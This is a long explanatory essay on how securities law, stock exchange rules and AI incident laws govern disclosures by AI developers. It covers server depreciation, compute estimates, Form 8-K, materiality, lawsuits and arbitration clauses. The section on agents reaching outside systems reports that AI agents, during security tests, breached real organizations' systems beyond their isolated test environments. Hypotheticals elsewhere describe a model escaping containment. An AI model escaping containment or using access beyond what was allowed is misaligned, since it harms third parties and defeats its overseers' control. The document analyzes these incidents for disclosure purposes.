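A company that owns its servers spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, which accountants call depreciation. Suppose Tallow buys $60 billion of servers. Its annual expense would be $10 billion if it expects them to last six years, or $15 billion if it expects four. If Tallow earns $12 billion a year before this expense, it would report a $2 billion profit under the first assumption and a $3 billion loss under the second. Its cash flow statement would show the same $60 billion purchase in both cases.

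A company that overestimates how long its servers will last has to record the remaining cost later. If Tallow assumed six years but had to scrap the servers after four, it would still have $20 billion of their cost on its books and would have to record all of it as a loss at once.

Large technology companies have disagreed about how many years to depreciate servers over. In January 2025, Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. The same month, Meta raised its estimate for certain servers to five and a half years, which it expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry estimated that the biggest cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argued that companies should not assume servers last longer than two or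 three years, because Nvidia releases better chips that often. Nvidia responded that customers were still heavily using chips it had released in 2020.

Both sides have a point, because a chip can run for six years and still earn much less in the last two, once newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Its owner can move it from training new models to easier work, such as answering simple requests, but has to find customers who will pay enough. Such customers are easy to find now, judging by what Anthropic paid for short-term capacity. But that price is evidence of a shortage, and old chips will be worth less if the shortage ends.

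SEC staff raised the subject with SpaceX while reviewing its offering. A company that changes its estimate must also disclose the effect on its profit, if material, so readers can adjust for the change when comparing years. Most of the risk on the machines Anthropic uses falls on the companies that own them. AI XPV Platform's lenders have limited their share of that risk, because Anthropic's rent is due to repay them within five years.

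### Estimating computing power from the accounts

Securities rules do not require an AI developer to disclose how many chips it has, what it does with them or what the resulting models can do. A government that wants to follow the growth of AI would like to know all three.

The accounts contain a hint about how Anthropic divides its computing between training models and serving them to customers. Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, equal to about 27% of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing. The other 73% did not necessarily all go on training, since it may include free users, safety tests and the staff's own use of the models. The $2.4 billion may also include expenses other than computing.

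Even an exact figure for research spending would not reveal the size of a training run, since $1 billion could pay for one enormous run or a hundred smaller ones. The accounts are even less useful for judging what a model can do. For example, Anthropic's reported revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third, mainly because of the price of short-term capacity, which is unrelated to how capable its models are.

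Outsiders can estimate Anthropic's total computing only roughly. SpaceX's original contract gave Anthropic more than 220,000 graphics chips and more than 300 megawatts of power for $1.25 billion a month, according to Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*. That is at most $50 billion a year per gigawatt. Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill of $9.9 billion would have bought about 0.8 gigawatts if all its suppliers charged that much, or 3.2 gigawatts if the average price was a quarter of SpaceX's.

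22V Research (2026) estimated from Anthropic's announced deals that the company had 2 gigawatts of capacity at the start of 2026. If that is right, SpaceX's price was far above the average, and using it to convert dollars into computing power would give much too low a figure.

22V Research expects Anthropic to have more than 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Anthropic's spending commitments, which come to about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, provide a way to test this. If its capacity averaged 15 gigawatts over that period, it would pay less than $8 billion a year for each gigawatt, under a sixth of what it first paid SpaceX. Prices may fall that far under long contracts, but it is at least as likely that Anthropic still has to sign many more contracts, or that it will reach 30 gigawatts later than 22V Research expects.

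Changes over time are more informative than any single total. Anthropic's computing expense in the first nine months of 2026 was more than four times what it had been a year earlier. Higher prices explain some of that increase, but surely not most. Developers sign contracts well before the machines start running, so the amount due within the next 12 months is also worth following from one report to the next, as long as companies still have to report quarterly. If that amount doubled, a government would have some months' notice of a large expansion.

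Filings can also help a government see which projects are likely to be late. Anthropic warned that some suppliers need outside financing to buy chips and might deliver less capacity, or none, without it. A researcher who counted every signed contract as a working data center would therefore overestimate how fast AI is growing. Checking the suppliers' filings for new debt and leases that haven't started would correct some of the error, but many smaller suppliers are private and don't publish filings.

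## Deciding whether a safety incident must be disclosed

Listed companies report their spending and contracts on a fixed schedule, but a safety incident can happen at any time. If a model escapes its test environment the day after a quarterly report, American securities law imposes no general duty on the company to tell the public immediately.

### Silence and half-truths

The leading case on silence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil that is typically almost 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5%, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this fuel oil was declining, and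 its share price fell by about 41%.

Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5. It relied on Item 303, which requires companies to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue. An appeals court held that leaving out such a trend could by itself support a fraud claim. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The part of Rule 10b-5 at issue bans both false statements and omissions that make a company's "statements made" misleading. If a company says nothing about a subject, it has made no statement that the omission could make misleading.

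The Court explained the difference with the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing to his parents is a pure omission, but telling them he had dessert is a half-truth, which the rule does cover.

Suppose Tallow AI has now listed its shares, and one of its models escapes. If Tallow has never told investors how it contains its models, they can't sue it for silence under this part of the rule. But if it then tells them that it "tests every model in an isolated environment" without mentioning the escape, it has told a half-truth. Developers therefore have an unfortunate incentive to publish little about safety, because that gives investors fewer statements to sue over.

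*Macquarie* gives companies only limited protection. The SEC can still enforce Item 303. Investors can also sue over a pure omission under section 11 of the Securities Act if a registration statement leaves out a material fact that the rules require. Silence about an incident is therefore riskier in a prospectus than in a quarterly report. The Court declined to decide what counts as a "statement", or whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 cover pure omissions.

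### Six questions to ask

A listed developer can work through the questions below in order. It should answer all of them, because one incident can trigger several duties.

| Question | If yes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a material cybersecurity incident? | Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Four business days after the company decides it is material |
| Does another item of Form 8-K apply? | Form 8-K under that item | Usually four business days after the event |
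| Does the stock exchange require prompt release? | Public announcement | Promptly, with exceptions |
| Does an earlier statement now mislead? | Correction | As soon as the company knows, if the statement was false when made |
| Is the company or an insider about to trade? | Disclose, or don't trade | Before the trade |
| Does it belong in the next periodic report? | Form 10-Q or 10-K | The report's normal due date |

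Item 1.05 is the closest thing American securities law has to an incident report. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity* summarizes the rule's definition of a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related ones, that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information systems or the information on them. The rule refers to systems that the company owns or uses, so if a company's own model gains unauthorized access to a system, whether the definition applies depends partly on whether the company owns or uses that system.

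The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. If Tallow discovers a break-in on a Monday and decides a week later that it is material, the form is due that Friday. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay". In the release that introduced the item, the SEC (2023) gave examples of unreasonable delay, such as postponing a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to gather its members, or extending the company's own deadlines for assessing incidents. A company also can't wait until it knows everything. If an intruder has reached its "crown jewels", the company may know enough to decide while the investigation continues.

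The form must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its material impact on the company. The SEC had proposed making companies report whether they had fixed the problem, but dropped that requirement after companies objected that the details could help attackers. Readers may therefore learn what a theft will cost a developer but not whether its servers are now secure.

A company can postpone the filing if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can allow up to 30 days, then another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, a risk to national security can justify 60 more. Only the SEC can grant a delay beyond those 120 days.

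Some companies want to announce an incident before they have decided whether it is material. In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, Gerding (2024), then head of the SEC division that reviews filings, encouraged them to use an item other than Item 1.05, such as Item 8.01 for "other events". Gerding added in a footnote that they must still determine materiality without unreasonable delay. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to Form 8-K, describes how the retailer Upbound used Item 8.01 in 2026 for incidents it considered "not material", while promising to reassess them. A researcher who searches only for Item 1.05 will miss such filings.

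No item of Form 8-K specifically covers AI incidents, but their consequences may trigger one. A company must report when a contract on which its business substantially depends ends, or when it decides that an important asset has lost much of its value. Filings about departures could reveal more about safety. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. The company must also report many executive departures, but it need not give the reason.

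Another rule, Regulation FD, bars a company from sharing material news with only some investors. If an executive deliberately gives a fund manager material news about an escape, the company must make it public at the same time, unless the manager has agreed to keep it confidential.

### What the exchanges expect

Nasdaq, where all six listed American developers trade, requires listed companies to promptly disclose any material information that they would reasonably expect to affect the value of their securities or influence investors' decisions. The New York Stock Exchange has a similar rule. Read alone, these rules appear to impose a general duty to disclose, which the statutes do not.

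Stock exchange disclosure rules are much weaker in practice. Nasdaq allows a company to wait if it can keep the news confidential and immediate disclosure would harm its legitimate business aims. Courts have generally not let investors sue over a breach of these rules, so enforcement depends on the exchange, which earns fees from the companies it would have to discipline. The rules have the most effect once news leaks. If rumors about an escaped model are moving Tallow's share price, the exchange can halt trading and press the company to clarify.

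### Earlier statements, trades and periodic reports

The next step is to check what the company has already told investors. Suppose Tallow said in March that no model had ever left its test environment. If a model had escaped unnoticed in February, the statement was false when Tallow made it, and Tallow must correct it on finding out. If the first escape came in April, the statement was true in March, and courts disagree about whether Tallow must update it. Repeating the statement in May would clearly be a problem, because it would then be false. Under the Ninth Circuit's decisions about Alphabet and Facebook, repeating a warning that a model "could" escape would also be a problem, because one already had.

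The rules on trading are clearer. Executives and staff who know material news may not trade until it is public, and the same applies to a company that sells new shares or buys back old ones. The SEC considered banning insiders from trading while a company decides whether a cybersecurity incident is material, but concluded that existing law already covered those trades. Trading restrictions could be hard to administer at a frontier developer, where dozens of engineers, most of whom own shares, may learn of an incident before the lawyers do.

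The need to raise money also limits how long a developer can stay silent. A company that sells shares or bonds has to make sure its offering documents are complete, and developers with very large computing bills may sell securities often.

An incident that doesn't require earlier disclosure may still belong in the next quarterly or annual report. Item 303 covers known trends and uncertainties, such as customers leaving after a breach. Item 103 covers material lawsuits, including some that a government is known to be preparing. Accounting standards require a company to record a probable loss that it can reasonably estimate, and to describe a reasonably possible loss if the amount would be material.

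### Whether Item 1.05 will last

The SEC had not removed Item 1.05 by 25 June 2026, when River Financial, a bank holding company, filed under it. The company amended that filing three times as it learned more, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*.

The banking industry has asked the SEC to rescind the item, along with the equivalent requirement for foreign companies in Form 6-K, in a joint petition on the agency's website. Gharia (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* that five trade associations repeated the request in April 2026, asking for a narrower rule with explicit safe harbors if the SEC does not rescind the item. In the letter, SIFMA (2026) and the other associations also opposed Item 106, which makes companies describe how they manage cybersecurity, arguing that it "places outsized weight on one risk type". They would presumably make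 the same objection to a new item for AI incidents.

The SEC may be receptive. LexBlog's *What's New on the SEC Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency's plans still include a project to "rationalize disclosure practices", which may revise Regulation S-K. The SEC scheduled the proposal for October 2026. Even if the SEC kept to that date, the proposal would be unlikely to change companies' obligations before mid-2027.

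If the SEC rescinds Item 1.05, investors may often have to wait for a periodic report to learn of a stolen model. The SEC rejected that approach in 2023 because the delay would depend on when in the quarter a company found an incident material. A company that did so early in the quarter would report the incident months later, and its shares would trade in the meantime at a price that did not reflect it. This is a strong argument for keeping some deadline, even if four days is too short.

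### Putting numbers into the materiality test

Most of these duties depend on whether the incident is material. If a developer has a market value of $1.7 trillion and an incident creates a 2% chance of losing 10% of that value, the expected loss is $3.4 billion (2% of $170 billion), or 0.2% of the company's value.

The company's lawyers could argue that a 2% chance of losing $170 billion is immaterial because the expected loss is $3.4 billion, or 0.2% of the company's value, and its shares move that much for no apparent reason on most days. Shareholders' lawyers could reply that any reasonable investor would want to know about a new threat to a tenth of the company's value. Both arguments are consistent with this calculation, which also treats the 2% chance as equal to a certain loss of $3.4 billion, though many investors would worry much more about the chance of losing $170 billion.

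The inputs are uncertain too. If the developer's engineers put the probability anywhere between 0.5% and 8%, the expected loss ranges from $850 million to $13.6 billion. Materiality also depends on how much the news changes what investors believe. If investors had already assumed a 1.5% chance, the incident adds only half a percentage point, or $850 million in expected loss.

Courts ask how a reasonable investor would have viewed all the facts, and do not apply a formula. The SEC likewise refused to set a numerical trigger for Item 1.05. It reasoned that damage to a company's reputation can be material even if it is hard to quantify, and that a theft of information may be material because of the harm to individuals or customers and the effect of that harm on the company.

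Hindsight makes the calculation even harder. Courts usually see these cases after the share price has fallen, when an outcome that seemed 2% likely may look predictable. A developer that records its estimate and reasons at the time at least has evidence of what it knew. If the developer ignored the estimate, though, shareholders suing it may also be able to use that record as evidence.

### Stolen model weights

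A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its maker's permission. An outsider who copies them jeopardizes the confidentiality of the developer's information, so the theft is a cybersecurity incident. An independent developer would find it hard to argue that the theft of its best model was immaterial. A corporate group like Alphabet could argue this more easily, particularly if the stolen model was old.

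Developers often keep their model weights on rented machines, but the SEC made no exception for incidents on systems owned by someone else. Whether an incident is material does not depend on who owns the systems. If weights are stolen from a cloud company's machines, that company might also have to report the theft, unless its own business suffered little.

The national-security delay seems especially likely to matter here. If a foreign government took the weights, investigators might not want to reveal what they know, and the public could wait four months or longer to learn of the theft. The developer's executives could not trade its stock in the meantime.

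Distillation is harder to classify. A competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains an imitation on the answers. The competitor may have broken the terms of service without entering any system it could not lawfully use, so Item 1.05 might not apply, even if the developer loses as much business as it would from a theft.

### Agents that reach outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Two days after OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own security tests (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). It found that Claude models had gained access to real systems at three organizations, although the tests were supposed to run in isolation. The effects of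 one incident reached 15 outside systems. In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) described unauthorized actions by agents from both companies during security evaluations.

Both developers were private at the time, so neither had to file a Form 8-K. If they had been listed, it is unclear whether Item 1.05 would have applied. The definition concerns the reporting company's own systems and information, whereas an agent that enters a third party's database puts the third party's information at risk. On this reading, a listed victim would have to consider filing, but the developer would not.

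The developer's position is weaker if the agent also took the developer's own passwords or changed its settings, because the agent has then compromised the developer's systems too. One could even plausibly argue that any escape damages the integrity of those systems, because containment is part of them. But the SEC wrote the rule with outside attackers in mind, and a cautious lawyer could defend either conclusion.

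Materiality would be a second obstacle. The three organizations' direct losses would probably be small compared with the value of either developer, although lost trust or new regulation could cost far more. The prospectus for Anthropic's public offering described the break-ins, and investors still paid $83 a share, above the expected range. They might have paid more without the incidents, but the price suggests that they did not see the break-ins as a grave threat to the business.

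A listed developer in this position would probably publish the news voluntarily, on its website or under Item 8.01. Its lawyers would then need to check every risk factor and safety claim that described an escape as hypothetical.

Anthropic's review also shows a weakness in any rule based on what a company has found. Anthropic already had the test records but began searching them only after OpenAI's announcement, and the deadline in Item 1.05 would not have started to run until someone looked. Anthropic was quick once it knew where to look. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* (Muncaster, 2026) covered the result on 31 July, eight days after the review began.

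### A dangerous capability before release

Suppose that three weeks before a launch, Tallow's testers find that its new model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K does not apply because nobody has entered a system without permission, and no other item of the form applies either.

What Tallow must tell investors then depends largely on how it responds to the finding, and securities law can require more disclosure from a cautious developer than from a reckless one. If Tallow postpones the launch by six months, it may lose billions of dollars in sales. The delay could be material under Nasdaq's rule, count as a known uncertainty under Item 303, and make an earlier statement about the launch date misleading. If Tallow instead launches on time with weak safeguards, its expected sales stay the same and it may have less to report.

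The reckless developer takes on a new risk of lawsuits and regulation, which may belong in its risk factor disclosures. But until somebody misuses the model, that risk is easier to describe vaguely than a missed launch date. Whatever Tallow decides, if the launch delay is material, insiders who know about it should not sell their shares until the company announces it.

### A user's death and a lawsuit

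Families have sued OpenAI over the deaths of people who used ChatGPT. If a family sues Tallow, the company will probably not have to file a current report, because Form 8-K has no item for deaths or ordinary lawsuits.

Item 103 covers the disclosure of lawsuits in periodic reports, but a company can generally leave out a claim for damages worth no more than 10% of its current assets. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, so its threshold would be more than $13 billion. Companies must add together cases that raise largely the same issues, but it would take more than 260 families seeking $50 million each to reach that threshold.

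The accounting rules could require Tallow to record a loss if it expects to settle. If the case is not material on its own, Tallow could include the amount in a total for all litigation, so readers might not learn that anyone had died.

The death becomes more important to investors if it reveals a wider problem. Internal messages might show that staff had warned about the same failure for months, or a court might order Tallow to stop serving teenagers, who provide a tenth of its revenue. If Tallow had told investors that its safeguards reliably detect users in crisis, the half-truth rule would matter more than the size of the legal claim.

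### Hong Kong and the European Union

In Hong Kong, unlike in the United States, a listed company has a general duty to disclose inside information to the public as soon as reasonably practicable after learning of it. This means specific information about the company that is not generally known to the people who trade its shares, and that would be likely to affect the share price materially if it were. The company is treated as knowing what its officers learned, or reasonably should have learned, in doing their jobs, so a director does not necessarily protect the company by avoiding questions about test results.

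A company need not disclose trade secrets or unfinished negotiations, provided it keeps the information confidential. Zhipu or MiniMax might claim the trade-secret exception for an unreleased model's abilities, but it would be much harder to claim for a break-in at a customer's data center.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation similarly requires an issuer to publish, as soon as possible, inside information that directly concerns it. The information must be precise and likely to have a significant effect on the price of the issuer's securities, meaning that a reasonable investor would be likely to use it in making investment decisions. An issuer can delay disclosure if publishing immediately would probably harm its legitimate interests, it can keep the information secret, and the information does not contradict its public statements. Since June 2026, issuers no longer have to announce the intermediate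 steps of a drawn-out process, such as a negotiation. The regulation would apply to Mistral if it listed in Paris.

Either rule would probably make a company disclose a serious theft sooner than American law would, and neither requires the theft to count as a cybersecurity incident. But both depend on the effect on the share price. If a model injures people and investors don't care, the company has no more to disclose under a prompt-disclosure rule than under *Basic*.

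### Reports to governments

Unlike securities rules, laws on AI and cybersecurity require reports to officials whether or not an incident matters to shareholders. They also cover privately held developers.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
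| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Federal cyber reporting law (CIRCIA), rule not yet final | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment |

Under SB 53, a developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines a critical safety incident more narrowly than the term suggests. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

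The break-ins of July 2026 probably did not meet this definition. There were no reports that they hurt anyone, and Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its models were trying to evade oversight. A theft of model weights would not qualify either, until someone used the weights to cause harm.

Developers that follow the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights) within 5, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15. A death to which a chatbot contributed could therefore require a report to EU regulators even if California law did not require one. It is less certain how these duties apply to a model that its developer is still testing.

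California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new model. Tallow's bioweapons finding would be more likely to appear in one of these summaries than in a Form 8-K.

The federal cybersecurity rule has taken longer. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported in July that the rule would require companies in essential services to report substantial incidents. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that it was still awaiting White House review in November. The final text will determine whether the rule covers a particular AI developer.

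Officials keep most of these reports confidential, so investors may never see them. The SEC also said that sharing information about an incident with a government does not in itself mean the company has found the incident material. But the reports create a dated record. If Tallow tells California about a critical safety incident on 10 May, its executives will struggle to claim that nobody had told them about it by the time they signed the quarterly report five days later.

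## Enforcing the duty to disclose

Tallow's dated report to California would help its shareholders only if someone could use it in a case about what the company told shareholders. The SEC and investors can both bring such a case, but they must prove different things, and both often depend on employees for evidence.

| Who acts | What they must show | What they can win | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
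| The SEC | A materially misleading statement, or a missing disclosure that the rules require; carelessness is enough for some charges | Fines, repayment of profits, bans on running a public company | Limited staff, and commissioners who may not want the case |
| Investors, under section 11 | A material error or omission in a registration statement | Losses measured from the offering price | They must trace their shares to the offering |
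| Investors, under Rule 10b-5 | A materially misleading statement, intent or recklessness, reliance, and a resulting loss | The losses that the deception caused | They need evidence of intent before they can demand documents |
| Employees | Original information that leads to a successful SEC case | 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million | Confidentiality agreements, and their own shares in the company |

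### The SEC's cases about AI

The SEC does not have to show that anyone relied on a false statement or lost money. Its best-known AI cases are about "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI.

The first two cases were against small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. They agreed to pay a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the charges, according to Reuters' *US SEC fines two investment advisers over AI claims* (2024). PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations* reported that Delphia's share was $225,000. Delphia had told clients that it used their personal data to make its investment algorithm smarter, but it had not done so.

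In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for taking orders. Presto had not told investors that another company owned the technology, or how often the system needed human help. The website State of AI calls this the first AI-washing case against a publicly traded company. Presto paid no fine. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a privately held company with a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the charges, contract workers completed them by hand.

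The SEC seems to have brought no new case of this kind in 2026. But Atkins promised in March to keep pursuing false claims about AI, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*.

None of these cases involved a frontier developer or a claim about safety. But Delphia's mistake would be easy to repeat in a safety document. If Tallow tells investors that it tests whether every model can help with biological weapons, but it skipped one model, it has described a procedure it did not follow. The SEC could prove that from Tallow's records without settling whether the model was dangerous.

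The SEC's current commissioners may be reluctant to bring a fraud case about safety testing. When an advisory committee asked for standard disclosures about AI in December 2025, Commissioner Mark Uyeda warned against using securities law as "a backdoor attempt to regulate AI". He was objecting to new rules rather than to fraud cases, but a case about safety testing would invite the same complaint.

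### The SolarWinds case

The SEC came closest to a case about safety claims when it sued SolarWinds, a software company, in October 2023. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russia had hidden malicious code in Orion, the company's network management program, and used it to spy on customers. The SEC also sued Timothy Brown, the company's head of information security. It had never before sued an individual over a cybersecurity incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*.

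Much of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, where the company said it required strong passwords and limited its staff's access to its systems. The SEC said internal messages described serious failings in both. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York let the fraud claim over the statement go ahead. SolarWinds had addressed the statement to customers, but investors could read it too.

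The judge dismissed most of the other claims. He treated the company's other statements before the attack as puffery, meaning praise too vague for an investor to rely on, according to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*. He also found that the Form 8-Ks the company filed after the attack were not misleading.

A frontier developer's published safety framework closely resembles the Security Statement. If Tallow's framework said that only 40 employees can copy its model weights when 900 can, shareholders could cite the SolarWinds ruling in a suit over that sentence. They could not cite it in a suit over a sentence saying that Tallow "takes safety extremely seriously". The ruling therefore gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer the vaguer sentence.

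No higher court reviewed the ruling. The two sides told the judge in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, but they never completed it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). On 20 November the SEC permanently dropped the case. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC described this as an exercise of its discretion and cautioned against reading the decision as its position on other cases.

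Morrison Foerster thinks the dismissal may mean the SEC is less willing to bring fraud cases over security statements. That seems likely, since the SEC dropped a claim that a judge had already allowed, although the evidence may also have turned out weaker than the complaint suggested. This gives developers little lasting protection, because the SEC generally has five years to seek a fine, and a future commission could sue over a safety claim made today.

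### What investors can sue over

Section 11 of the Securities Act is the harsher of the two main laws for a company that has just gone public. Suppose Tallow sold 100 million shares at $50 each in its offering, and its prospectus stated that no model had ever left its test environment. In fact, one model had left, but the only engineer who knew had told nobody. When the news comes out, the shares fall to $35.

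The buyers can claim $15 a share, or $1.5 billion in total, even though nobody lied. If Tallow proves that $5 of the fall came from a general drop in technology shares, it owes $1 billion. Its directors and banks can escape liability by showing that they investigated the prospectus with reasonable care, but Tallow has no such defense.

Under Rule 10b-5, the same buyers would probably get nothing, because they must show that the company's executives knew the statement was false or were reckless about whether it was true. Since 1995, they have also had to set out strong evidence of this in their complaint, before they can demand internal documents. They often get this evidence from former employees. Rule 10b-5 is still useful because it covers what a company says after its offering, including in interviews and on its website.

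Section 11 is also limited because buyers can claim only for a fall below the offering price, which was $83 in Anthropic's offering. Someone who paid $111.50 when trading opened has no claim under section 11 while the shares stay above $83, and they were selling for about $90 in late November.

Buyers must also trace their shares to the registration statement they are suing over, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 in a case against the messaging company Slack. People who bought directly in the offering can do so easily. People who bought on the exchange can do so only if they bought while every share on the market came from the offering. Companies traditionally prolonged that period with a lockup, an agreement that stops insiders from selling for about six months. Cohen Milstein's *Locked Out* (2026) argues that SpaceX's departure from this practice threatens investors' ability to recover.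 The law firm represents shareholders and so has an interest in this argument, but the courts have been as strict as it fears. In 2005 the appeals court that covers Texas ruled against a buyer even though 99.85% of the shares on the market had come from the offering.

Anthropic's finance chief sold shares from newly exercised options eight days after trading began. Those shares did not come from the offering, so anyone who bought on the exchange after that day may be unable to trace their own shares to the offering.

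Congress excluded initial offerings from the 1995 safe harbor for forecasts. The usual justification is that a company going public has no earlier public forecasts for investors to check, so investors rely unusually heavily on the prospectus. Now that Anthropic is listed, it can use the safe harbor for a forecast of when a model will be ready, but not for statements about the present or the past, such as how the model performed in last month's tests.

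Investors filed 15 class actions related to AI in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). All 15 included claims under section 10(b), the part of the 1934 Act behind Rule 10b-5, and only one also included a claim under section 11. They were 13% of the main group of cases but accounted for $385 billion, or 73%, of the fall in market value. That figure includes all of the fall in share prices around the disclosures, whatever the cause, so the investors could not expect to recover anything close to it.

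Seven of the 15 suits concerned AI development and five concerned data centers. The categories do not show whether any suit was about safety. Cybersecurity, the closest established category, had no new suits in the half-year for the first time since 2016. Lawyers who work for a share of the settlement need a large fall in the share price, and technical failures often do not cause one.

Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic appears to have faced a class action over its offering by early December 2026, though Anthropic had been listed for only about two weeks. Four days after SpaceX listed, SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC that the prospectus did not mention the exodus of xAI's co-founders after SpaceX bought the company, Bloomberg Government reported.

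### Clauses that block class actions

Investors recover far more through class actions than through the SEC. In 2024, class action settlements returned $3.7 billion to them, compared with $345 million from SEC enforcement, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *SpaceX’s IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize*. Labaton, like Cohen Milstein, represents shareholders, and its comparison leaves out SEC fines that punish the company but go to the Treasury rather than to investors.

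A company can try to prevent class actions by requiring each shareholder to bring claims alone before a private arbitrator. SEC staff used to discourage this, and in 2012 the investment firm Carlyle dropped such a clause from its planned offering after they objected. The SEC reversed course in *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers* (2025), announcing that such clauses would no longer affect whether it lets a registration statement take effect early. It reasoned that the securities statutes do not override the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, relying partly on a 2013 decision in which the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause even though a claim would cost more to bring than it could win. The SEC acknowledged that the clauses could deter or prevent some investors from filing claims.

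SpaceX was the first major company to use the new policy in an offering. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, explains how its clause works in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026):

1. The bylaws send every shareholder claim to the Texas Business Court, a state court that opened in 2024.
2. Only federal courts can hear claims under the 1934 Act, including those under Rule 10b-5, so the Business Court has to decline them.
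3. Any claim that the Business Court can't take goes to arbitration.
4. Shareholders may not sue as a class in either place, whether they are suing SpaceX or the banks that sold the shares.

Suppose a shareholder owns 100 SpaceX shares and loses $40 on each because of a false statement. No lawyer could afford to sue a company of that size over $4,000. A pension fund with 5 million shares would have lost $200 million and could still bring a case. The bylaws therefore take the remedy away from most investors except the largest. If more than three shareholders bring similar claims within three years, all but the first must wait, even though its result does not bind the others.

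Manesh thinks the ban on class actions is more likely to survive for Rule 10b-5 claims, where the Federal Arbitration Act supports it, than for section 11 claims in the Business Court. Lawyers told Law360 (*SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits’ Orbit So Easily*, 2026) that somebody will certainly challenge the arrangement and that it could leave SpaceX with an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

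SpaceX also restricts derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf. Only holders of at least 3% of the shares can bring one. That stake was worth about $53 billion at the offering price, according to Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*.

Anthropic is a Delaware company, so it would find it harder to copy SpaceX. In 2025 Delaware amended section 115 of its corporation law to require that any clause about where shareholders can sue leave them at least one court in the state. Two Freshfields lawyers argue in *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) that the amendment does not ban arbitration, because its text never mentions it. Manesh replies in *Rebuttal to “Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses”* that the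 official synopsis does mention arbitration. The synopsis allows a company to choose arbitration only if shareholders can still go to a Delaware court.

Manesh has the better argument about what Delaware's legislators meant. The lawyers' fallback argument, that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides Delaware's law, is stronger. Manesh answers that arbitration depends on consent, and that a state which creates a company can refuse to let its charter include an arbitration clause. No court has settled the question. By May 2026, only one publicly traded company, Zion Oil & Gas, a Texas company, had adopted such a clause since the SEC changed its policy.

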